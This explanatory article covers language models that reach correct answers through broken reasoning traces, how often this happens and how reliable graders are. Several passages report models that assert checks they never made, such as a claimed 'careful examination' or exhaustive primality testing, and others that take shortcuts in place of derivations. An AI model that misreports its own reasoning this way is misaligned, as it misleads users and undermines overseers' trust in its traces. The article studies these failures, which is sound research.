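# How to tell lucky guesses from hidden competence when a reasoning trace contradicts a correct answer

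## What could explain a correct answer with a broken trace?

Large language models usually write out some reasoning before they answer a hard question, and sometimes the reasoning is wrong but the answer is right. In one grade-school problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out how much she makes a day. A 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that 3 + 4 = 6, that 10 eggs were left to sell, and that Janet makes $20, but its final answer was $18, which is correct.

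Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) produced this case on purpose in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They placed the false sum at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The model never corrected the sum in its reasoning, but in the text it then wrote for the user, it added three and four again and got 7.

A model's trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. A trace is broken if, read literally, it does not support that answer, because it contains an error, leaves a gap or reaches a different conclusion. Most mathematics benchmarks score only the final answer, by comparing it with a reference answer, so a correct answer earns full marks even if the trace is broken. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) uses the term "false positive" for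 a correct answer that such scoring accepts despite a flawed solution.

A model also computes outside the text it writes. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper on what models can do without their traces, explains that a trace of T tokens gives the model T passes in sequence instead of one, and that the written tokens carry information from each pass to the next. A broken trace can still carry a lot of correct information, as Janet's trace does with the 16 eggs and the $2 price.

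A model can compute an intermediate result without writing it down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin" without writing "Texas", but the researchers found activity inside it that represented Texas. When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

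### Four combinations of trace and answer

If a grader marks the trace and the answer separately, there are four possible results.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace right** | Ordinary success | The model reasons its way to the right answer and gives another |
| **Trace wrong** | **The case at issue** | Ordinary failure |

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) uses the same grid to study the opposite mismatch. In one case, a user asks the open model Qwen3-32B a multiple-choice question about tonsils and then writes "Are you sure?" The trace reaches the correct option, C, but the model answers D.

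Studies differ in what they mean by a correct trace. Li and colleagues and Phan and colleagues look only at the conclusion the trace reaches, while other researchers check the steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check the steps on synthetic word problems whose full structure is known. The program tests whether each step uses quantities that the trace has already defined, whether those are the quantities the problem requires, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the trace ends at the quantity in question. In one problem, two different quantities both equal 21, and a trace that adds the wrong one fails even though its sum is correct. However, the program ignores which operation combines two quantities, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

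A broken trace can also be an accurate record, because a model may follow a bad method, write it down accurately and still get the right answer. Such a trace is faithful but invalid. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the information that the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct and consistent with each other and with the conclusion.

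In other cases, the written steps cannot fully explain the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a trace that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the correct value of 13 without comment. They conclude that computation outside the written steps produced the answer. That seems right, but it leaves open what kind of computation it was. The paper's main worked example is the 5-12-13 triangle, a textbook standard, so a model could remember the 13.

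### Six kinds of flawed solution

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed manual classification of such solutions in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They collected four solutions to each of 170 competition mathematics questions from Qwen3-4B, a small open model that they had trained with rewards for correct final answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaws. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then applied the list to the solutions and noted anything it missed.

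| Flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, sees that n² + n is even, and declares it even for every n (it is) |
| Irrelevant error | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x |
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0; the solution is x = 2 |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the largest one, which the question is about, is |
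| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| "Miracle step" | 21 | Solves an equation to get x = −827, then continues with x = 73, the correct value |

Several of these can be explained without a guess or hidden computation. The absolute value removes the sign error, so the written steps still lead to 5. A strict examiner would take off a mark for the missing check that x is not zero, but the derivation still produces the answer. Irrelevant errors and neglected preconditions together account for 49 of the 131 flaws in the table. Whether they should count is partly a matter of taste, and Wang and colleagues let their annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer.

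A less obvious explanation is coincidence, where a faulty method happens to give the right answer. In one of Mang and colleagues' cases, a point is moved six times, and each move has three parts: reflect the point in the x-axis, shift it up by 2, and reflect it in the y-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model treated each part as a whole move, so it went back two moves instead of six. Making this move twice returns the point to where it was, so going back two moves or six gives the same correct answer, (−7, −1). This is a kind of luck, but it comes from the problem, so unlike guessing, the same faulty method would give the right answer on this problem every time.

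Overgeneralizations and unverified assumptions look more like guesses backed by some evidence. For example, three test cases make a rule more likely but don't prove it.

The remaining cases are the miracle steps, where the text offers no route to the answer. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model recalled these answers from memory, partly because it could often produce them with no trace at all. But annotators identified these steps from the written trace alone, where a recalled answer looks the same as one the model computed without showing its work.

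### The rival explanations

A lucky guess, in the strict sense, is a correct answer that the model had no problem-specific reason to prefer. The chance of being right without solving the problem, called the guess rate, depends on the answer space, which is the set of answers that the task permits or that the model would plausibly give. If the model is equally likely to pick any of four options, the guess rate is one in four.

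Many researchers use "lucky guess" more loosely. *SEABED* (2026), a Southeast Asian benchmark for reasoning about audio, applies the term to a correct answer whose stated reasoning is ungrounded or contradictory. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) applies it to any correct answer with wrong or irrelevant reasoning. Both definitions roughly describe a broken trace and leave the cause open. Under either one, Janet's $18 would count as lucky because of its trace, even though the model visibly redid the sum.

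In an informed guess, the model uses partial knowledge to narrow the possible answers, then picks the correct one without deriving it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds. In pattern guessing, the model generalizes from a few observed cases. In formula guessing, it proposes a formula based on memory, plausibility or physical units, then fits the constants. One model audited in the paper wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before it tried a candidate.

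Their category also includes traces that aren't broken, because they ask whether a solution uses the skill the problem was meant to test. In one of their examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated the primes' size from the sixth root of the product, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer, and the trace supports it even if the method may not be the intended one.

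Recall means producing an answer stored from training instead of computing it. Nwadike and colleagues define memorization as near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen, which typically survives only small changes in wording. Remembering a theorem and applying it correctly is ordinary problem-solving, not recall. Janet's problem comes from GSM8K, a public benchmark, so both the question and its answer, 18, could have been in a model's training data.

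One possible explanation is hidden computation, in which the model carries out problem-specific steps in its activations without writing them in the trace. Hidden competence is the broader ability to solve a whole class of problems this way, and it should carry over to new problems of the same kind. A single case where the model corrects an error without writing the correction down is therefore only weak evidence of hidden competence.

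A harmless error is a real error or gap that leaves the answer unchanged, like the stray minus sign before the absolute value or the miscounted moves that led back to the same point. Sometimes the grader is mistaken and takes a short but sound step for a gap. Mang and colleagues found that the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini was often so terse that annotators struggled to judge it. The reference answer can also be wrong, in which case an answer that matches it is wrong too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit that threw out 86 of 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert-written questions, because the questions were flawed.

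More than one of these explanations can apply to the same answer. Mang and colleagues show a solution to a problem about a pair of unknown functions, f and g. After two failed attempts, the model states the correct pair without deriving it. It checks the pair only for n = 1, declares it the general solution, and then makes a harmless calculation error. The model may have recalled the pair or computed it without showing the steps, then made an informed guess that it holds for all n. A model can also use two routes to the same answer at once. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step route through Texas alongside a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

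### What each explanation predicts

One answer rarely settles which explanation is right, but researchers can change the conditions so that each explanation implies a different answer. If Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs instead of 16, she makes $26. A model that computes the answer silently should give $26, while one that only remembers the old problem should still give $18. If researchers could find where the model represents the 7 eggs she uses and change that 7 to a 6, a model computing silently should answer $20 to the original problem, while one relying on recall should still answer $18.

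Changing the numbers in a problem also exposes errors that gave the correct answer by coincidence. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but cancelling them in 26/64 gives 2/4, which is wrong. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors that mark student work, advises question authors to check whether a known error gives the correct answer for the values they chose, and to change the values if it does.

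Removing the trace gives a result that is harder to interpret. A model that recalls the answer should still get it right, and so should one whose hidden computation fits entirely in its activations. But hidden computation may also use the correct parts of a broken trace, so a failure without the trace does not rule it out. In the table, "chance" means the success rate of a blind guess, and the last row assumes that the grader misread a sound trace. If the reference answer may be wrong, someone has to check it first.

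| Explanation | The model answers without a trace | The options change | The numbers change | The problem is new | An internal intermediate value is altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | Right at chance | More plausible options, fewer hits | Right at chance | Right at chance | No predictable shift |
| Informed guess | Better than chance; wrong answers tend to be near misses | Fewer hits if the new options are plausible too | The range moves with the numbers; hits stay occasional | Much the same, if the same clues are available | The range may shift, without settling on one answer |
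| Recall | Usually right | Right while the stored answer is on offer; a stored letter fails after reordering | Wrong, often with the old answer | No better than guessing | Answer stays the same |
| Hidden computation | Right if the steps fit without written text | Little change | Right, with the new answer | Right on problems of the same kind and difficulty | Answer becomes the one that the altered value implies |
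| Harmless error | May fail, because the written steps did the work | Little change | Right until the new values expose the error | Right wherever the error does not matter | Answer changes if the sound steps use that value |
| Grader's mistake | May fail, as it may with any sound trace | Little change | Right, again with a sound trace | Right on problems of the same kind and difficulty | Answer changes if the written steps use that value |

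## How often does this happen, and can the verdict "broken" be trusted?

How often a correct answer comes with a broken trace depends on how hard the problems are and what counts as broken. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made an early count in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They built Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, and checked some of its solutions by hand.

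One study tested a model on 100 questions from MATH, a set of school-level competition problems, using 20 from each of five difficulty levels. About 8% of the model's correct answers came with incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The rate was below 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, but with 20 questions per level, that 30% represents at most six solutions. The 8% average gives more weight to the levels where the model was right more often.

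Lewkowycz and colleagues also let the model try each question 256 times. On some questions the correct answer turned up only once, and they examined 25 of these solutions. They put the share with faulty reasoning at roughly 30%, but that figure depends on how the grader treats minor mistakes. Six of the 25 were clearly flawed, four had the right approach with a minor mistake, four skipped steps, and eleven were fine. The flawed share is 24% without the minor mistakes and 40% with them.

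The human graders also made a mistake. One problem asks for sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) × sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). Minerva treated arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5 as arcsin 0.9, and the difference as arcsin 0.1, then multiplied 0.9 by 0.1 to get 0.09. Both substitutions are false. The answer is right only because the true expression simplifies to 0.5² − 0.4², which equals (0.5 + 0.4) × (0.5 − 0.4). Lewkowycz and colleagues classified this solution as correct reasoning with missing steps.

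Wang and colleagues found the same rise with difficulty in open models from 2024. Larger models were sometimes less reliable. On problems from AIME, an American competition, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate of flawed solutions than a general-purpose model with 70 billion, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

### Shortcuts on hard science problems

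In 2026, Ren and colleagues ran a much larger audit of newer models on harder problems, looking for what they call solution hacking. A solution is a hack if its answer is correct but a shortcut replaces an essential step that the problem was meant to test, and nothing else in the solution properly establishes the answer.

To apply this, a grader first asks whether the shortcut replaced the central step, since guessing an incidental value doesn't count. The grader then asks whether the method avoids the skill in question, since an unusual method may still be legitimate. Finally, the reasoning has to show that the answer must be right, not just that it fits some of the conditions.

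Guessing a compound and checking it against the data can be a hack or part of a clean solution. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that it contains 81% thallium, and stopped. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack, because the model never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%) and so had not ruled them out. In a clean solution to a similar problem, a model used the data to derive an equation linking the masses of the salt's two parts before trying iron, and it used the same equation to exclude the alternatives.

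The main collection contains 3,528 solutions from eleven models, covering competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of language models judged each of these, along with 603 solutions to easy, mostly textbook problems. It flagged 2.2% of the solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam questions.

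Part of that rise comes from the choice of models. Ren and colleagues gave the easy problems only to strong models, while the harder sets include weak ones such as GPT-4.1. With only the strongest current version from each model family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. The rate also depends on more than difficulty. The panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a very hard physics benchmark, but 42% on the mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam, possibly because some types of answer are easier to guess and check.

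These percentages include wrong answers, even though the definition covers only correct ones. The panel never saw the reference answers, so it judged right and wrong solutions alike. For correct answers alone, the flagged share ranges from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

| Model | Correct answers | Flagged, of all solutions | Flagged, of correct answers | Correct and not flagged |
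|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The choice of rate matters most for weak models. The panel flagged 60.4% of GPT-4.1's solutions, but only about 7% of those had the correct answer. Among the strong models, GPT-5.5 has the highest plain accuracy, but Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rank above it when flagged answers are dropped.

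Newer models don't always take fewer shortcuts. In a separate comparison, Ren and colleagues had a single outside model judge successive models from the same company. It flagged 50.3% of all solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, 20.4% from Claude Opus 4.7, and 35.2% from Claude Opus 4.8.

### Illogical steps in competition mathematics

A narrower definition gives lower rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) searched for clearly illogical steps that help the model reach its answer and that it never identifies as illogical. They selected 215 problems with hard-to-guess answers from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates.

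Arcuschin and colleagues discarded every solution with a wrong answer and had a language model pick out the steps the written argument depends on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of these steps, such as whether it contains an obviously invalid deduction and whether it is retracted in a later step. The researchers reviewed by hand the solutions that met all eight criteria.

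Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had such a step in 13 of its 69 correct solutions (18.8%). With extended thinking, the count was 5 of 114 (4.4%). It was 3 of 81 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. The counts are small, and Arcuschin and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds.

One example is a 2024 problem about finding all positive integers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a single set of numbers, which failed. It then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n ≥ 2. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination.

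### Problems that invite flawed solutions

Mang and colleagues built a set of questions that tend to produce broken traces. They gave their small baseline model 32 attempts at each question and kept the questions where it reached the correct answer at least once and every correct answer came with flawed reasoning. They then gave the remaining 32 questions to stronger models.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
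|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with thinking) | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (with thinking) | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These rates are a poor guide to mathematics problems in general because of how Mang and colleagues selected the questions. The rates do show that much stronger models can also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning on these questions. The differences between models are less certain. GPT-5 had 4 flawed solutions in 29, so its underlying rate on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. The figure for o4-mini is also less reliable because its solutions were so terse.

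### Why the rates don't combine into one

Averaging these figures would mix different things. A shortcut can consist entirely of correct steps, as in the thallium problem, where the one calculation the model made was right. A genuine derivation can also contain a harmless error. Ren and colleagues tested how far shortcuts and step errors overlap by running an automatic checker that looks only for errors in individual steps. It found no errors in 14.7% of 109 correct solutions with shortcuts and reported an error in 53.0% of 117 correct solutions without them. Counting step errors would therefore often give a different verdict on the same solution than counting shortcuts.

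Another standard is whether a source text supports each step. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) applies it to questions that come with passages, such as encyclopedia articles or the short arguments in law school admission tests. It calls a step unfaithful if the step contradicts the passage or adds a claim that the passage neither states nor implies, even if that claim is a true fact from the model's memory. This meaning differs from the one Nwadike and colleagues use, because a step that the passage doesn't support may still accurately record how the model reached its answer.

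In the 437 traces of their test set, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still end in the correct answer. The share of correct answers that have a flawed trace is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common flawed traces are and how often the other traces end correctly. Suppose half of the flawed traces end correctly. If 10 of 100 traces are flawed and 80 of the other 90 end correctly, then 5 of 85 correct answers have a flawed trace, or 6%. If 60 of the 100 are flawed and 35 of the other 40 end correctly, the share is 30 of 65, or 46%.

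The test set is also atypical, because Pham and colleagues wanted hard cases and filled it with traces on which three language models had disagreed.

A contradiction between the whole trace and the answer seems much rarer. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) removed the final answer from each trace and asked a language model which multiple-choice option the rest supported. The questions were mostly factual, in subjects such as history and geography. In English, the trace failed to support the model's own answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of cases, depending on the model. That range includes wrong answers, for which mismatches were several times more common. The published figures imply a rate of roughly 0.6% to 2% among correct answers.

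This test would catch a trace that argues for B before the model answers C. It would miss the Putnam solution above, where the trace clearly concludes that n = 1 but gives no valid argument for it.

### How often the graders are wrong

Most of these counts rely on language models as graders, so grading mistakes affect the results. Ren and colleagues used a majority vote of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and tested this panel against 21 experts with PhDs in the relevant fields. When one of the three models had written the solution, it did not vote, and the panel flagged a problem only if the other two agreed.

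The experts labeled solutions without knowing how an automatic grader had judged them. Ren and colleagues describe a sample of 300, but their error counts add up to 293.

| | Experts: shortcut | Experts: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel: flagged** | 63 | 32 | 95 |
| **Panel: not flagged** | 40 | 158 | 198 |
| **Total** | 103 | 190 | 293 |

The panel agreed with the experts on 221 of 293 solutions, or 75%. A grader that never flagged anything would still have agreed on the 190 solutions the experts considered clean, or 65%. The panel missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts that the experts found, and 32 of its 95 flags, about one in three, were mistakes.

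The reliability of the verdict "broken" varies a lot by subject. The published rates imply that, in this sample, 34 of 43 flags were right in mathematics, 15 of 22 in physics and 14 of 30, just under half, in chemistry.

Ren and colleagues looked for the source of such mistakes by comparing the experts' labels with those of an earlier grader, which was mostly Gemini working alone. The grader tended to accept text that looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had done the work. In one case, a model claimed that exhaustive testing had shown a number to be prime. The grader accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867. The grader also made the opposite mistake, treating honest errors as fabrications and standard approximations as attempts to swap the problem for an easier one.

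Graders also differ in how strict they are, so the reported rate of shortcuts depends on which grader is used. When three models judged the same 300 solutions with the same instructions, Gemini flagged shortcuts in 26.4%, Claude in 25.8% and GPT-5.2 in 46.4%.

Studies that defined a flaw differently had similar trouble. Wang and colleagues built a test from 453 human-checked solutions and found that GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at spotting the flawed ones. In the *GRACE* project, three newer models all agreed on whether a step was faithful for only 79.2% of steps. Arcuschin and colleagues did better on the 2024 Putnam exam, where they confirmed 14 of their method's 17 flags by hand, but the method looks only for obvious failures. Ovalle and colleagues compared their grader with humans on just 24 traces, and it matched the humans on 15, which is too weak a check to support a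 measured rate of one or two percent.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. In Ren and colleagues' study, only one expert labeled each solution and later reviewed their own labels, so we don't know how often two experts would have disagreed. The experts also found that about 3% of the problems were defective, with wrong reference answers or conditions that nothing can satisfy. Pham and colleagues used pairs of annotators who, after training, agreed well on which steps were unfaithful.

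### From the test sample to ordinary use

Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because the panel's misses outnumbered its false flags. Whether misses outnumber false flags depends on how common shortcuts are, and they made up 35% of the expert sample. If only 10 of 100 solutions contained a shortcut and the panel made errors at the same rates, it would catch about 6 and wrongly flag about 15 of the other 90. It would report a rate of about 21%, twice the true rate, and most of its flags would be wrong.

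But the error rates can't be the same everywhere. If the panel wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions to easy problems, it could not have reported a rate of only 2.2% on those problems, so its false-positive rate there must be much lower.

The choice of sample also affects the error rates. Ren and colleagues picked 107 solutions that the earlier grader had flagged and 193 that it had passed, because a random draw would have contained too few shortcuts. As a result, the sample has too many clean solutions that look suspicious, which probably exaggerates the panel's false alarms, and too few shortcuts that look like proper derivations, which probably makes the panel seem better at catching shortcuts than it is. Both effects support the claim that the rates on hard problems are too low, but we can't tell from them by how much.

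Ren and colleagues did correct for the sampling, though only for the earlier grader. In physics, it flagged about 13% of the solutions from the three models in the expert sample. The experts confirmed 53.6% of its flags and found shortcuts in 16.7% of the solutions it had passed. The estimated true rate is therefore

0.536 × 13% + 0.167 × 87% ≈ 22%.

About two-thirds of that 22% comes from solutions that the automated grader had passed, so the estimate depends heavily on a single expert's judgment of each one.

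The expert labels all cover competition problems and frontier benchmarks, which are much harder than most questions people ask a model. The closest figure for ordinary questions is the 2.2% on easy problems, or about 13 flagged solutions out of 603. If the panel wrongly flagged even 1% of clean solutions, about half of those 13 would be mistakes.

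## How much of a score could guessing alone produce?

Researchers can estimate how much a model guesses without reading any traces, using only its score and the guess rate. Suppose that a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest, and that each guess is right with probability g. Its accuracy p is then

p = s + (1 − s)g.

Rearranging this gives the classical correction for guessing:

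s = (p − g) / (1 − g).

If a model gets 40 of 100 four-option questions right, g is 25% and s is 0.15/0.75, or 20%. It solved about 20 questions and guessed on the other 80, getting about 20 of those right, so about half of its correct answers were guesses. If the questions had ten options, the same score would put s at about 33%. The model would then have guessed on about 67 questions and got about 7 right, which is about a sixth of its 40 correct answers.

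"Solved" covers every reliable way of getting the answer, including recall and hidden computation, so a high s doesn't mean that the traces are sound.

### The penalty for wrong answers

Educational testers have used this correction since the early twentieth century, often as a penalty for wrong answers. On a question with k options, blind guessing produces an average of k − 1 wrong answers for every right one. Testers can therefore estimate the number of lucky guesses by counting the wrong answers, and they subtract 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. In the four-option example, 60 wrong answers lead to a deduction of 20 points, which lowers the score from 40 to 20, as before. Until 2016, the SAT, an American college admission test, deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question, so guessing blindly was no better on average than leaving the question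 blank.

The two versions agree only if the test taker answers every question, which the scoring of language models often guarantees. In the leaderboard data that Kearns (2025) analyzed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the scoring software counted the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so no question was left blank.

The correction makes scores comparable when questions have different numbers of options. *MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses a chance-adjusted score for questions about film and other arts, each with one correct answer among four to eight options. Other questions have several correct options, and the model must find them all. If two to four of six options are correct, there are 50 possible sets, so a blind guess is right only 2% of the time.

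A corrected score can also be negative. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) applies the formula to tests of whether models agree with their own earlier output. GPT-5 scored −0.05 on one test, with a standard error of 0.16, which is indistinguishable from chance. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on another, with a standard error of 0.18. No model can solve a negative share of questions, so a clearly negative score means the assumed g was too high, because something led the model to the wrong answer more often than blind guessing would have.

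### The guessing parameter

The simple formula treats all questions alike. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many large exams, allows the chance of solving a question to depend on both the question and the test taker. Its three-parameter logistic model gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. The guessing parameter, c, is the level that P approaches as ability falls.

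This is the same mixture as before, with c in place of g and 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) in place of s. If c is 0.25, guesses will make up less than 3% of a model's correct answers to questions it has a 90% chance of solving, and 83% of its correct answers to questions it has a 5% chance of solving.

For people, c is the probability of correctly answering a question that is much too hard for them (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*). Language models guess differently. Säuberli and colleagues tested 18 open models on school and language exams and found that most, especially the very large ones, put almost all their probability on one option. Such a model would almost always choose the same option when asked a question again, even if that option was wrong. Models are also so sensitive to the order of the options that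 the researchers averaged each model's answers over four orderings.

Kearns fixes c at one over the number of options, for tasks with between 2 and 19 options. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates c for each question from the results of more than 3,000 language models. The paper describes c as covering correct answers that weaker models give "for unintended reasons", which is broader than guessing. The estimate would rise if a question had leaked into the training data of many weak models, because they would answer it from memory, or if weak models happened to favor the position or wording of the correct option. Kearns's formula can't be applied to GSM8K, one of the paper's five benchmarks, because the model writes a number instead of choosing from options.

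Li and colleagues also tried leaving c out. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, including c improved their estimates of both ability and accuracy. Results on the other four benchmarks were mixed. Leaving it out sometimes gave slightly better estimates of ability but often required a longer test. A fitted c can therefore help describe how weak models do on a question, but it doesn't measure how often they guess.

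### Why the guess rate is rarely one over the number of options

A model that can't derive an answer may still do better than blind picking. In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on multiple-choice microeconomics questions and found that the models often used the answer choices to reach the correct response instead of deriving it. For example, a model asked for the price at which supply equals demand could try each price on the list. Ruling out just one of four options raises g from 25% to 33%, which cuts the estimated share solved from 20% to 10% for the model with 40% accuracy.

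The options can also lower the guess rate. Raman and colleagues found that models sometimes solved a simpler or different problem instead of the one in the question. If the options include the answer to that other problem, models will tend to pick it, and g may fall well below 25%. At a g of 10%, the estimated share solved would be 33%.

A model's habit of choosing a particular letter changes its guess rate only if some letters are correct more often than others. If each of four letters is correct equally often, a model that always answers C still gets 25%.

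Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, compare three baselines that treat such imbalances differently. They tested whether models can recognize emotions in speech. The uniform baseline picks every option equally often, and the most-frequent-answer baseline always gives the commonest correct answer. The third, the prediction-marginal baseline, uses the model's own habits:

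expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ,

where pᵢ is how often the model gives answer i and qᵢ is how often i is correct. This is the score the model would get on average if someone shuffled its answers and assigned them to the questions at random.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Given both the audio and a transcript, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open audio model, scored 39.1% on clips in which the speaker's words and tone conflict. The last column of the table uses each baseline as g in the correction formula.

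| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Estimated share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10.0% | 32% |
| Prediction-marginal | 23.6% | 20% |
| Most frequent answer | 39.0% | 0.2% |

The most-frequent-answer baseline shows that a program could get almost the same score without listening to anything. But it is a poor estimate of how often this model's guesses succeed, because the model didn't give the same answer every time. The prediction-marginal baseline is closer to what the model did, but it counts all of the model's answers, including answers to questions it solved, so some of what looks like a habit of favoring certain answers may be knowledge.

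This is clearest in the part of the test where models read emotionally neutral sentences without audio, and "neutral" is always the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6%, which implies that it solved 96% of the questions if the baseline is uniform guessing (12.5%), but none if it is the prediction-marginal baseline, which is also 96.6%. The score and the prediction-marginal baseline match because, when only one answer is correct, a model's accuracy is how often it gives that answer. The prediction-marginal baseline therefore can't distinguish a model that recognizes neutral sentences from one that always writes "neutral".

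### Measuring the guess rate

A more direct method is to remove the information needed to solve a problem and count how often the model is still right. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) did this as a check in a study of whether models can correct an earlier mistake from only a short note about the problem. The problems were logic puzzles about things like seating and ordering, each with three to five possible answers. For the check, the note listed the possible answers but no clues.

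Uniform guessing would be right about 30% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was right 17% of the time. Grok 4.3, a much stronger model, was right 12% of the time when the request to recheck gave the location of the error, and 4% when it didn't. Kwon reports that the models declined to answer or stuck to a value instead of guessing freely.

Each of these figures comes from only 24 attempts. Llama's 17% is 4 out of 24, and a model that guessed uniformly would get 4 or fewer right about one time in nine. Grok's results, 3 and 1 out of 24, are stronger evidence of a rate below 30%.

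The measured guess rate changes how to interpret the main experiment. When the note kept a damaged version of one clue, Grok recovered the correct answer in 42% to 50% of attempts. The correction formula implies that it solved 17% to 29% of the puzzles if g is 30%, or 34% to 43% if g is 12%. Llama recovered the correct answer in only 5% to 16% of attempts, no better than its own guess rate.

Kwon concludes that Grok worked out the answers from the remaining clue. That probably explains some of its success, but a partial clue also helps a model guess. If the clue rules out one of three possible answers, a guess between the other two is right half the time. A guess rate measured without any clues doesn't include this advantage.

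How often a model guesses also depends on the answer format. Kwon gave eight models arithmetic problems with all the relevant figures removed. Six never gave a number, while Qwen2.5-7B gave a wrong one in 54% of attempts. When the format required a number, models that had previously declined gave arbitrary ones, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 still declined about half the time. A guess rate measured when models can decline may therefore underestimate guessing on a test that forces them to choose an answer.

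### Guessable answers without options

Many mathematics benchmarks ask for free-form answers, and researchers often treat the guess rate as zero. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption on the training set of MATH, a benchmark of school-level competition problems. They sorted 7,399 reference answers by form and estimated how often a random answer of the same form would be correct. They call a form bounded if that rate is at least 0.5%. Five forms qualified, covering 55.95% of the problems.

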